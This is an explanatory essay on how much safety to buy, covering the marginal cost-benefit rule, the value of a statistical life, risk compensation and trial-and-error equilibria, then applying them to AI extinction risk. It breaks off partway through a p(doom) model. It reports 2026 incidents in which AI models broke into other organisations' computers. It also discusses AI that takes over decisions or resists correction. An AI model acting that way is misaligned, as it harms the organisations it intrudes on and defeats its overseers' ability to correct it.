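# How much safety to buy: cost-benefit and equilibrium reasoning, and why advanced AI strains it

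## What does it mean to choose how much safety to buy?

The economics of safety is the study of how much people, firms and governments give up to make harm less likely, and how much they ought to. Economists treat safety as a good like housing or food. More of it costs more, and resources spent on it cannot be spent on something else. US presidents have required or encouraged federal agencies to reason this way about regulations since the early 1980s. More recently, economists have applied the same reasoning to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which its own developers warn could do catastrophic harm.

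Safety spending means anything a decision-maker gives up to lower a risk. This is usually money, but it can also be staff time, computing power, forgone sales, or months of delay.

### Why the answer is almost never zero risk

*The Value of Risks to Life and Health* (Viscusi, 1993) crudely estimates the most the United States could have spent to prevent each accidental death. Its entire national product would have come to about $55 million per death, leaving nothing for food or anything else.

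Each further cut in a risk tends to cost more than the last. The asbestos standard that US workplace regulators issued in 1972 cost $7.4 million for every life it saved, and their stricter 1986 standard cost $89.3 million per life. By the estimates Viscusi collected, fire protection in aircraft cabins saved lives at $200,000 each, while a proposed limit on formaldehyde would have cost $72 billion per life. The money spent to save one life under the 1986 asbestos standard could have saved more than 400 through cabin fire protection, provided there were still enough unprotected cabins. A government that insists on eliminating one risk entirely therefore lets people die from other risks that it could have reduced for less money.

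How much to spend on reducing a danger depends on how far a given sum lowers the risk and how much people value the reduction, so the size of the danger alone does not settle it. In Viscusi's table of yearly risks, a doomsday asteroid, with a figure based on a 1991 newspaper report, ranks above accidents at work. Few people would have moved the workplace safety budget into asteroid defence, since better highway guardrails bought more safety for the same money.

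### The marginal rule

A chemical plant shows how the calculation goes. Without precautions, it has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm. The owner can spend x million dollars a year on safety, and the yearly risk is then

p(x) = 2% · e^(−0.5x).

Under this formula, each extra million dollars spent on safety removes about 39% of the remaining risk. The first million cuts the risk from 2% to about 1.2%, which prevents $7.9 million of expected harm (the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss). The fifth million prevents only about $1.1 million, and the sixth about $0.65 million. Partway through the fifth million, each extra dollar starts to prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

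To find the exact point, write L for the loss and choose x to minimise the total of safety spending and expected harm:

x + p(x)L.

The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means

−p′(x)L = 1.

Here p′(x) is the change in risk from one more unit of spending. It is negative, so the left side is the expected harm that the last dollar prevents, and the right side is the dollar itself. The marginal rule is therefore to buy safety until the last unit costs as much as the expected harm it prevents. For the plant, with L at $1,000 million, the condition becomes 10 · e^(−0.5x) = 1, which gives x = ln(10)/0.5, or about $4.6 million a year. The risk falls to 0.2%, and the total of spending and expected harm falls from $20 million to about $6.6 million.

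The plant's owner could spend another $4.6 million to bring the risk down to 0.02%, but the total would rise to $9.4 million because the extra spending would prevent only $1.8 million of expected harm. No finite budget would bring the risk to zero.

Two features of the example return when the loss is much larger. First, the best budget grows much more slowly than the loss. Raising the loss tenfold, from $1 billion to $10 billion, only doubles the best budget, from $4.6 million to $9.2 million. Second, less effective spending can either raise or lower the best budget. The formula uses the number 0.5 for effectiveness, meaning how far a given amount of spending lowers the risk. With a $1 billion loss, if that number falls to 0.1, the best budget rises to $6.9 million, even though that money now only halves the risk. If it falls to 0.05, the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar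 prevents no more than a dollar of harm. Weak safety measures can therefore be a reason to spend more or to spend nothing, depending on how weak they are.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same rule to the chance that AI causes human extinction. His condition is

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

In this equation, δ(x) is the probability of extinction when each person spends x on preventing it, V is the wellbeing a person can expect over the rest of life if the danger passes, and β discounts that future wellbeing to its present value. The wellbeing that one more dollar of ordinary consumption would bring now is u′(c). Dividing both sides by u′(c) gives the plant's equation, with L replaced by βV/u′(c), the dollar value of a person's remaining life.

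The rule assumes that the decision-maker knows p(x) and regards a 0.2% chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $2 million. It also requires L in dollars, which is awkward when the loss includes human lives.

### How a lower risk of death gets a price

Suppose $300 million of the plant's $1 billion loss is damage to the owner's property, and the other $700 million represents 70 deaths, valued at $10 million each. The $10 million is a value of a statistical life, or VSL. A VSL is the most a person would pay for a small cut in their risk of death (their willingness to pay), divided by the size of the cut.

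*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the "value of statistical life" (VSL) is $10 million. Nobody in the group has named a price for their own certain death or anyone else's. EPA at one point proposed to drop the term because it sounds like a price on someone's life, and to quote dollars per one-in-a-million reduction in risk instead. A VSL of $10 million would then be quoted as $10.

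People can't directly buy a 1-in-100,000 reduction in their risk of death, so economists study choices that implicitly trade money against danger, such as buying a smoke detector. Most of the evidence comes from jobs. Of the 26 studies behind EPA's standard figure, 21 compared wages with the risks of the work, and the other five surveyed people about what they would pay.

The wage studies rest on Adam Smith's suggestion that employers have to pay extra to fill unpleasant or dangerous jobs. Thaler and Rosen (1976), in *The Value of Saving a Life*, turned this idea into a method of measurement. They imagine equally skilled workers and jobs that differ only in the probability of an accident. A worker takes a riskier job only if the extra wage makes up for the extra danger. A firm can pay for guards and alarms and fill its jobs at a lower wage, or do without them and pay higher wages. Wages adjust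 until the number of applicants equals the number of jobs at every level of risk. The resulting wages are an equilibrium, meaning that no worker or firm has a reason to choose differently, given what the others do. The workers who mind danger least end up in the most dangerous jobs, at firms where safety would be expensive to provide.

Viscusi gives the formula for the wage a worker demands. Let U(w) be the worker's wellbeing at wage w when healthy, and V(w) the wellbeing after an accident. The worker is equally content with any mix of wage and risk that keeps (1 − p)U(w) + pV(w) the same, and along that line

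dw/dp = [U(w) − V(w)] / [(1 − p)U′(w) + pV′(w)].

The numerator is how much worse off an accident would leave the worker. The denominator is how much one more dollar is worth to the worker, averaged over the two outcomes. Dividing by it converts the loss into money. An extra dollar is worth less to richer people, so they demand more money to accept the same danger, which is why US agencies raise the VSL as real incomes grow.

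Thaler and Rosen also work out a special case that helps explain why economists learn more from deaths than from lost working days. If an accident costs only a fixed share k of the wage, and workers can insure against it fully at a fair price, then the wage must be W(p) = C/(1 − pk), where p is the probability of an accident and C is a constant. Expected earnings are then C in every job, and the extra pay for risk doesn't depend on how workers feel about danger. Insurance cannot compensate the person who dies, so the extra pay for a risk of death does depend on how workers feel about that risk, which is what economists want to find out.

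Researchers can estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) by dividing the extra pay for a more dangerous job by its extra risk of death. If two jobs are alike except that one kills an additional 1 worker in 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year more, the VSL is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. In practice, the extra pay is harder to measure. Well-paid people tend to choose safe jobs, so danger and low wages often go together in raw data, and researchers must first allow for education, experience, injury benefits and much else. The resulting VSL applies only to small changes in risk near the level the worker already faces.

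At the point where a worker and a firm agree, the extra pay measures both what the worker would give up for slightly more safety and what that safety would cost the firm. Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The value of a statistical life*, cite this double role to explain why policy analysts adopted the VSL. The market satisfies the marginal rule here without anyone having to calculate it.

Economists dispute whether the labour market works like this. *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti, 2023) calls the model a cornerstone of the economics of wages but reports that its estimates have faced "persistent credibility challenges", partly because workers cannot move freely between jobs and partly because those who do move are not a random sample. Peter Dorman and Les Boden go further, finding little persuasive evidence that dangerous work earns extra pay at all, according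 to Conversable Economist's *Do Riskier Jobs Get Correspondingly Higher Pay?* (2021). If a worker has no other job to go to, an employer need not pay extra for danger, and a small premium then reflects the worker's weak bargaining position more than any indifference to the risk of death. This objection is a good reason to treat an official VSL as a rough figure, though it does not give agencies a better one.

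### What US agencies use now

The usual round number for the value of a statistical life is still $10 million, but US agencies now use higher figures. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, now gives $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services' *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) sets a central value of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. EPA's guidance page still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, to be updated to the year of the analysis. Fortune (2026) puts the agency's figure in recent use at about $11.7 million.

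The HHS range is wide, but the plant's best safety budget varies proportionally much less. With 70 deaths valued at $6.6 million each, the best budget is about $4.1 million a year. At $21.5 million each, it is about $5.8 million.

Leaving the deaths out altogether matters more, and EPA came close to doing that in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that the agency, alongside a rule on turbines, stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone when it writes clean-air rules. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), EPA's reason was that its dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. The agency will still estimate emissions cuts while it considers other techniques.

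Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA had published ranges and probability distributions alongside its central estimates for decades. They also point out that the turbine analysis still states the industry's costs in dollars, with six lines on their uncertainty. The second point seems stronger. Uncertainty about the benefits is a reason to show a range, and leaving them blank invites readers to treat them as zero. An analyst who did that with the plant would have only $300 million left in L. Using the marginal rule, the analyst would then recommend $2.2 million of safety spending and a yearly risk of 0.67%, more than three times the risk at the optimum.

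In February the Consumer Product Safety Commission made a smaller change. It had decided in 2024 to test its rules with a VSL for children at twice the adult value. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), it withdrew that guidance and returned to one value for all ages. The commission objected that the evidence came from four surveys, about half of them outside the United States, and that a person's VSL would have halved on their eighteenth birthday.

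Analysts account for timing with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future costs and benefits. A $1 billion loss twenty years from now counts as about $554 million today at 3%, and about $258 million at 7%. HHS uses both rates, which reduce the 40.7 years an average 40-year-old American can still expect to live to 23.1 and 13.7 "present" years. *Circular A-4* (2025), an article on discounting, describes how the White House budget office lowered the central rate from 3% to 2% in its 2023 guidance. At 2%, the $1 billion loss would count as $673 million. But the office rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The choice of rate matters little for a factory accident next year, but a great deal for a harm that falls mostly on people decades from now.

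### What is best, what people accept, and what happens

The plant's $4.6 million is the social optimum, the level of safety that is best when everyone's costs and benefits count. What people will accept and what the owner will do are separate questions, and in the plant's case they have different answers.

Suppose the 70 people at risk all live outside the plant, and the owner would owe their families nothing if they died. Their deaths are then an externality, which is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The owner weighs safety spending only against the $300 million of damage to the plant, and stops at $2.2 million. Spending $4.6 million instead would leave the owner about $1 million a year worse off but spare the neighbours about $3.3 million of expected harm. The extra safety is therefore worth more than it costs, but the owner has no financial reason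 to buy it.

The neighbours have their own risk tolerance, which is the level of risk a person, firm or society will accept in return for a benefit. The town might accept a yearly risk of 0.5% for the jobs and tax revenue, and holding the risk to that level would take $2.8 million of safety spending. It might insist on less risk if there were another large employer nearby, or accept more in a bad recession.

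| Case | Safety spending per year | Yearly risk | Spending plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | $0 | 2% | $20.0 million |
| Owner counts only damage to the plant | $2.2 million | 0.67% | $8.9 million |
| The most risk the town will accept | $2.8 million | 0.5% | $7.8 million |
| Social optimum | $4.6 million | 0.2% | $6.6 million |
| A tenth of the optimal risk | $9.2 million | 0.02% | $9.4 million |

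A town can also be stricter than the optimum and refuse the plant even at 0.2%. Residents have good grounds to refuse if they expect to bear the risk without being compensated. A policy passes EPA's benefit-cost test if the winners gain enough that they could in principle compensate the losers, and EPA notes that the test ignores who the winners and losers are.

What people accept and what happens both depend on how the parties respond to one another, and an equilibrium is where those responses settle. Economists apply the idea to market prices, adjustment through experience, and strategic play between rivals, which all work quite differently.

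Wages can give the owner a reason to reduce risk when the people at risk are employees. Suppose the 70 are employees. At a VSL of $10 million, a cut in the yearly risk of death from 0.3% to 0.2% is worth about $10,000 a year to each of them, so the owner can fill the jobs for about $700,000 a year less. Because this saving equals the fall in expected harm from their deaths, the owner has a reason to choose the socially optimal level of safety, even without a regulator or any concern for others. This requires that the workers know the risk and could work elsewhere, and it does nothing for the families outside the fence.

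People can adjust safety through experience without knowing p(x). After an accident they demand precautions, and after some quiet years they grow tired of paying for them. Safety settles where losses no longer lead anyone to change precautions, which is close to the level of risk the public tolerates. How well this works depends on how often accidents happen. If a plant at the optimum has an accident once in 500 years on average, an industry of 1,000 such plants can learn a lot from its two accidents a year, but the owner of a single plant will learn almost nothing from its record.

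Each rival chooses the best response to what it expects the others to do. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes AI companies as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by making a certain choice whatever the others do, but all end up worse off when everyone makes it. Each company reasons that it should stay in the race because the others will continue even if it slows down, and because it may be more careful than they are. Racing is an equilibrium because no company can improve its own position by leaving, even though nobody, possibly including the companies, considers it the best outcome.

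### What an AI developer buys

A company that trains AI models spends on safety in different ways from a chemical plant. It uses computing power to test its current model for dangerous abilities instead of training a stronger one, and it has researchers work on keeping the model under control instead of making it more capable. It may also restrict what the model will do and lose some customers, or hold a finished model back for three months, which delays both its revenue and the benefits to users. Some of this spending pays for itself, since a model that reliably does what its users ask is easier to sell, so it is hard to say how much any company spends on safety alone. Jones is nevertheless confident that the total across the industry and government is far too low. A developer applying the marginal rule would also need p(x), for which it has no record of past accidents like an insurer's,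 and would have to decide how much of L to count when most of the people who might be harmed are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

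## Do societies settle at an acceptable level of risk by themselves?

Chauncey Starr, an engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought accident records could show how much risk people accept. His 1969 paper "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" assumed that society had already reached an "essentially optimum" balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, according to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. If he was right, analysts don't have to work out p(x) or put a price on a life. They can look up how many people an activity kills and how much people gain from it, and treat that combination as one society has accepted. Economists call this method revealed preference, because it infers what people want from what they do.

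Starr compared the risk of death from driving, flying, electric power and other activities with a dollar estimate of each one's benefit. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his main results. For the same benefit, the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, such as food preservatives. The acceptable risk R also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit B,

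R = kB³,

where k is a constant, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous. Starr also suggested that people use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick. As travel became safer more people took it up, until nearly everyone took part and the risk levelled off close to that of disease.

Otway and Cohen refitted Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary activities, Starr had only four data points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because natural hazards have no benefit. In the other three, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and 64 for involuntary ones. The two fitted lines also cross, so the acceptable risks for the two kinds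 of activity don't differ by a fixed factor of 1,000.

Starr also found that risk rose with the cube of miners' wages, but he counted the whole wage as payment for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the work itself, the relationship became roughly linear. Starr's estimate of the benefit of electricity was also uncertain. He put it at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would fall without electricity, while an estimate based on the utilities' output gave at most $100. Under the cube rule, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen concluded that such a simple formula probably doesn't exist, and noted that people who cited Starr often left out his caveats.

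Even with better data, Starr's method could not show that the level of risk a society settles at is the "optimum", because some of the people who bear the risk may have no say in it. The owner of the chemical plant settles at a risk of 0.67% a year and stays there because the neighbours who might die have no say. An analyst who applied Starr's method to the plant's accident record would mistake the owner's choice for the town's.

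In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how much risk would be acceptable from each. The members generally considered current risks too high, and the risks they perceived had little to do with the benefits they perceived. They were, however, willing to accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, as Starr had claimed. Later surveys gave similar results, which Slovic and colleagues take as a sign that people are dissatisfied with how markets and regulators have balanced risk and benefit.

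Members of one organisation don't represent the public, though the later surveys make this less of a worry. A bigger problem is that people can tell a researcher a risk is too high without giving up anything to reduce it. Even people living near a plant with the optimal risk of 0.2% would like a lower risk if somebody else paid for it. The surveys therefore can't show that society has bought too little safety, but they do undermine Starr's assumption that people who live with a risk have agreed to it.

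They also complicate his distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks. People care whether a risk is familiar, whether they can control it, whether it is shared fairly, and whether it could kill many people at once. Many of these judgments go together, and most of the variation reflects how much people dread a risk and how well understood they think it is. The more they dread a risk, the more strictly they want government to regulate it. Experts mostly judge risks by expected deaths per year, so they and the public can disagree about whether the same accident record is acceptable.

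### Do people use up the safety they are given?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed in his theory of risk homeostasis that each person has a fixed target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to stay at it. Drivers with safer cars would drive faster or pay less attention until they were in as much danger as before. The economist Sam Peltzman similarly argued in 1975 that drivers who wear seat belts feel more secure and so drive less carefully, which endangers pedestrians and cyclists (Cohen and Einav, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, 2003). He concluded from US accident data that federal car-safety standards had not reduced total road deaths, because more deaths outside cars offset the lives saved inside them.

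Wilde's version makes a precise prediction. Write a driver's yearly risk of death as

r = c · d,

where c is the number of crashes a driver has in an average year and d is the chance that a crash kills the driver. Laboratory evidence suggests that a belt prevents 40% to 50% of deaths among people in the front seats. At 45%, d falls to 0.55 of its old value, so a driver who wants r to stay the same can crash 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as often. Pedestrians get no protection from the belt, and their risk rises by about 80%.

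The best-known evidence for Wilde's theory is a study of taxis in Munich. Some of the cabs had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during a hard stop, and the others had ordinary brakes. Both groups crashed at about the same rate, apparently because the drivers with better brakes drove more aggressively, which offset the entire safety benefit. However, the study covered only one device and only people who drive for a living.

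US seat-belt laws provide a much larger test, because the states passed them in different years. Cohen and Einav collected figures on belt use and road deaths for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful even if they save lives. Some earlier studies had ignored this and concluded that belts encouraged reckless driving. Cohen and Einav reproduced some of those results. When they then used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused, the apparent harm to people outside cars was no longer statistically significant.

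They estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Raising national use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well short of the federal government's estimate of 5,536. The strictest laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised use by about 22 percentage points, while laws that let police fine only drivers they had stopped for another offence raised it by about 11.

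*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved to the stricter law. The stricter laws were associated with a 5% to 9% fall in deaths among people in cars. The main results showed no rise in deaths among people outside cars, but a few alternative calculations did. When Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, moving from the weaker law to the stricter one was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions.

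The lasting fall in deaths among people wearing belts is consistent with drivers offsetting part of the benefit by taking more risk, but not with a fixed target for risk. Before the laws, about 30% of people wore belts in the average state. If belts prevent 45% of deaths, a 22-point rise in belt use should have cut deaths in cars by about 11% with no change in driving. The measured fall was 5% to 9%, so drivers may have offset between about a fifth and a little over half of the benefit. That range probably overstates the offsetting, since cautious people are more likely to obey belt laws and would have had fewer crashes anyway. The taxi drivers may have adjusted more because a driver notices anti-lock brakes at every hard stop, whereas a belt does not change how a car handles.

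### What trial and error needs

Even without a fixed target, experience can hold risk near a steady level. Suppose the chemical plant's owner learns only from accidents. Each accident leads the owner to add a dollars to the yearly safety budget, and in each quiet year the budget slips by b dollars. If the yearly risk is p, the budget changes on average by

pa − (1 − p)b,

and it stops drifting when

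p = b/(a + b).

If a is $2 million and b is $10,000, the risk settles at about 0.5%, which happens to be the most the town would accept. When the risk is higher, accidents happen often enough to push the budget back up.

The size of the loss doesn't appear in the formula, so it matters only if a worse accident provokes a bigger reaction. For the plant to settle at the optimum of 0.2%, an accident would have to add 499 times as much to the budget as a year without one takes away, and there is no reason to expect people's reactions to produce that ratio. Trial and error can therefore settle at a stable level of safety that is far from the best one.

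It also needs frequent accidents, which a single plant does not have. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, accidents would be 200 years apart on average, and in that time the plant's budget would slip by $2 million and its risk would almost triple. US roads provided far more feedback, with roughly 40,000 deaths a year in the period Cohen and Einav studied. Police and hospitals notice nearly every death, and the country survives to change its laws. Drivers also have a strong reason to be careful because they could die themselves, although pedestrians bear part of the risk.

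A catastrophe from advanced AI could stop this process from working, because if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to raise the safety budget. Only the quiet years beforehand would influence spending. Each year without a disaster would make safety spending look more wasteful, and the people who wanted to cut it could point to a perfect record. A disaster that killed many people but left governments and companies intact would allow a response, though too late for its victims.

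Smaller accidents could still provide a warning. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer. But it greatly affected the structure and prospects of the whole nuclear power industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people took it as a sign of possible future trouble, which would explain why the reaction was out of proportion to the harm.

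This is also the best argument for releasing AI systems gradually. If a company releases a slightly more capable model every few months, it can discover how the model fails while the failures are still small. Its customers and regulators can learn at the same time, and outside researchers can look for problems the company missed. A company that keeps its models private until they are very powerful may have to learn many of those lessons when mistakes do much more harm. Waiting for certainty before any release could also mean never releasing, because some failures only appear in ordinary use.

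The argument holds only if small failures have the same causes as large ones. An AI agent that misuses one stolen password is a useful warning about agents that could break into thousands of computers. But engineers can learn little from it about a danger that appears only at a higher level of ability, or about a system that behaves well only because it is too weak to get away with anything else. Engineers also need enough time between releases to find the cause of a failure and fix it, so that they aren't still studying one model when the company replaces it.

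A society that knows about a danger also needs the power to act on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a tension between the conditions that help a society learn about a technology's risks and those that help it control them. Gradual release can make this tension worse, because people learn more about the technology with each release, but each release also brings in customers and investors who will object if a government or the company later tries to withdraw it.

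### What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

Four large AI developers reported in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in July that its AI had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed break-ins at three organisations. Meta reported one in August, and Google reported three in September. The Meta and Google incidents happened during tests of the models' hacking abilities.

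These accidents were survivable, and there were enough of them to learn from, but they were much harder to see than car crashes. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems a week before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic identified its three cases after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google's model broke into the three companies in May, and Google disclosed this four months later, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. A developer or regulator who set precautions in June based only on publicly known accidents would have missed several break-ins.

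The organisations that were hacked had not chosen the risk either, which makes them more like Peltzman's pedestrians than his drivers. The developers suffered some of the consequences, through bad publicity and pressure for regulation, but the intruders were in other companies' systems.

The feedback did change behaviour. OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised safety concerns, and Anthropic later delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks. It is harder to tell whether accidents became less frequent, because some of the incidents reported in late summer had happened months earlier.

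The delay should also be compared with the company's current pace. Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. At that speed, a company could stop all development for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it would have in 92 weeks at the 2025 pace. Anthropic delayed only the training of one model, so it probably lost less progress than it would have by stopping all development.

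Better safety measures could speed development up again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Such a rule would stop a developer while its safety work lagged but let it train a more powerful model whenever that work succeeded, much as a driver with better brakes can go faster at the same risk. Safety research would then lead to more capable models instead of a lower chance of disaster. How good that trade is depends on the level of risk the rule allows and on what people gain from the more capable models.

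## How much risk of extinction would the benefits of AI justify?

A rule that lets developers train more powerful models whenever their safety work succeeds still has to set an acceptable level of risk. Economists have tried to work out that level for the extreme case, in which AI either makes everyone much richer or kills everyone. They look for the probability of death at which a person would find the gamble as good as life without AI. The person should take the gamble if the risk is below this cutoff and refuse it if the risk is above.

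The cutoff depends partly on how much people value staying alive. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts from a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live 40 more years. That makes a year of life worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much people gain from being richer. Relative risk aversion (θ) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If someone consumes twice as much, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when θ is 1 and a quarter as much when θ is 2. Economists call the θ = 1 case logarithmic utility, because wellbeing then rises with the logarithm of consumption.

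A simplified illustration shows how much θ matters. Count today's consumption as 1 and the wellbeing of a dead person as 0, and let a year of life be worth six years' consumption today. A person's wellbeing in a year is then

u(c) = 6 + ln c if θ = 1,

u(c) = 7 − 1/c if θ = 2.

Both formulas give 6 today. Suppose AI kills the person with probability p and otherwise raises their consumption to c for the rest of their life. The gamble is worth taking as long as (1 − p)u(c) is at least 6, so the cutoff is

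p = 1 − 6/u(c).

If AI raises consumption tenfold, yearly wellbeing rises to 8.3 for θ = 1 and 6.9 for θ = 2, which puts the cutoffs at about 28% and 13%. If it raises consumption a hundredfold, the cutoffs are about 43% and 14%. The θ = 2 cutoff barely rises because wellbeing, 7 − 1/c, can never reach 7, so no amount of wealth would justify a risk above one in seven. With θ = 1, wellbeing has no upper limit, so enough wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

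### Growth with a risk every year

Jones, whose paper appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), first imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use makes consumption grow by g. It also brings a hazard rate δ, which is the probability per year that the AI kills everyone, given that it has not done so yet. Another year is worth the danger as long as

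δ · v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and it equals 6 today. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the extra consumption. Population size and the discount rate multiply both sides equally, so they drop out.

Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the usual US rate, and tries a hazard rate of 1%. Society should then run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With θ = 1 that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches about one in three. With θ = 2 it takes only 4.5 years, during which consumption grows 57% and the total risk reaches 4%.

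If the hazard rate is 2%, society should never switch the AI on, even with θ = 1, because 2% times 6 is 12%, which is more than 10%. If the rate is 1%, the best policy with θ = 1 is to use the AI for 40 years. Jones calls both hazard rates "completely made up", and the model is little help to anyone who can't tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

### Why richer societies accept less risk

Society eventually stops because people value life more, relative to consumption, as they get richer. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, had already reached this result for dangerous technologies in general. A 2013 version of that paper begins with what he calls a Russian roulette model. Research usually produces an idea that raises consumption by a share ḡ, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the person who gambled on it. Research is worth the danger as long as

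ḡ > π/(1 − π) · v(c).

Suppose a successful idea raises consumption by 2%. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, people should accept a risk of up to about 0.33%. If θ is 2, then by the time consumption has doubled, a year of life is worth 13 years' consumption and the acceptable risk has fallen to about 0.15%. Any fixed risk eventually becomes too high, and research stops. The same happens if θ is 1, though much later. Continuing research forever can be best only if θ is below 1.

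Research can also make life safer, and in Jones's fuller model scientists move from inventing consumer goods to inventing things that save lives. In a 2013 summary of this work, he reports that health's share of US research and development rose from around 7% in 1960 to more than 25% in 2006. This fits the theory, but an ageing population and advances in biology could also have caused the rise.

### Wealth against longer life

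In Jones's second model, the danger comes all at once. If society adopts AI, everyone dies immediately with probability δ. Otherwise, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, and mortality may fall as well. Writing U(g, m) for total wellbeing with growth g and yearly mortality m, Jones gets the cutoff

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

He also considers a "singularity", in which AI makes consumption infinite at once.

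| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For θ = 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of 4.9%, well below the 13% in the illustration. It is lower because people would get richer without AI too, which halves the one-in-seven ceiling to 7.1%, and because the gains from AI take time to build up.

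Halving mortality makes a much bigger difference. It doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the θ = 2 cutoff from 4.9% to 29%. With θ = 2, greater wealth can make each year a person would have lived anyway at most a sixth better than today, whereas an extra year of life adds the whole value of a year. Hall and Jones (2007) use the same reasoning to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their income on health.

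In the illustration, doubling a person's remaining life would justify a 50% risk even if nobody got any richer. If consumption also rose tenfold, the cutoff for θ = 2 would be about 57%. Without a longer life, someone with θ = 1 would need consumption to rise about 400-fold to justify a 50% risk. Jones's 29% is lower than 57% because he discounts the future, so halving mortality raises the value of a lifetime by only a third.

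The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people alive today, who will all die without some medical breakthrough. If AI multiplied remaining life by ten, the θ = 2 cutoff in the illustration would be 91%.

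In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he sees in the paper "abhorrent". A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper objects that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. One reply is that concern for existing people can be part of a more plausible view. Bostrom notes in his introduction to the paper that he set aside the perspective of minimising existential risk. How much weight future generations deserve is a separate dispute, but the surgery comparison has a more immediate weakness. A surgeon has records of how often the operation works, whereas Jones and Bostrom have to assume how many years of life AI would add. Medical advances that less dangerous AI could also deliver shouldn't count as a reason to take the risk.

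### When would people rather not have the technology?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they revised in April 2026, arrive at far lower cutoffs. They start with the probability p₁ that someone builds AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people. With probability p₂, that AI takes over the most important decisions. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI would resist correction when its goals later turned out to be wrong. The probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent loss of control, is

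p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

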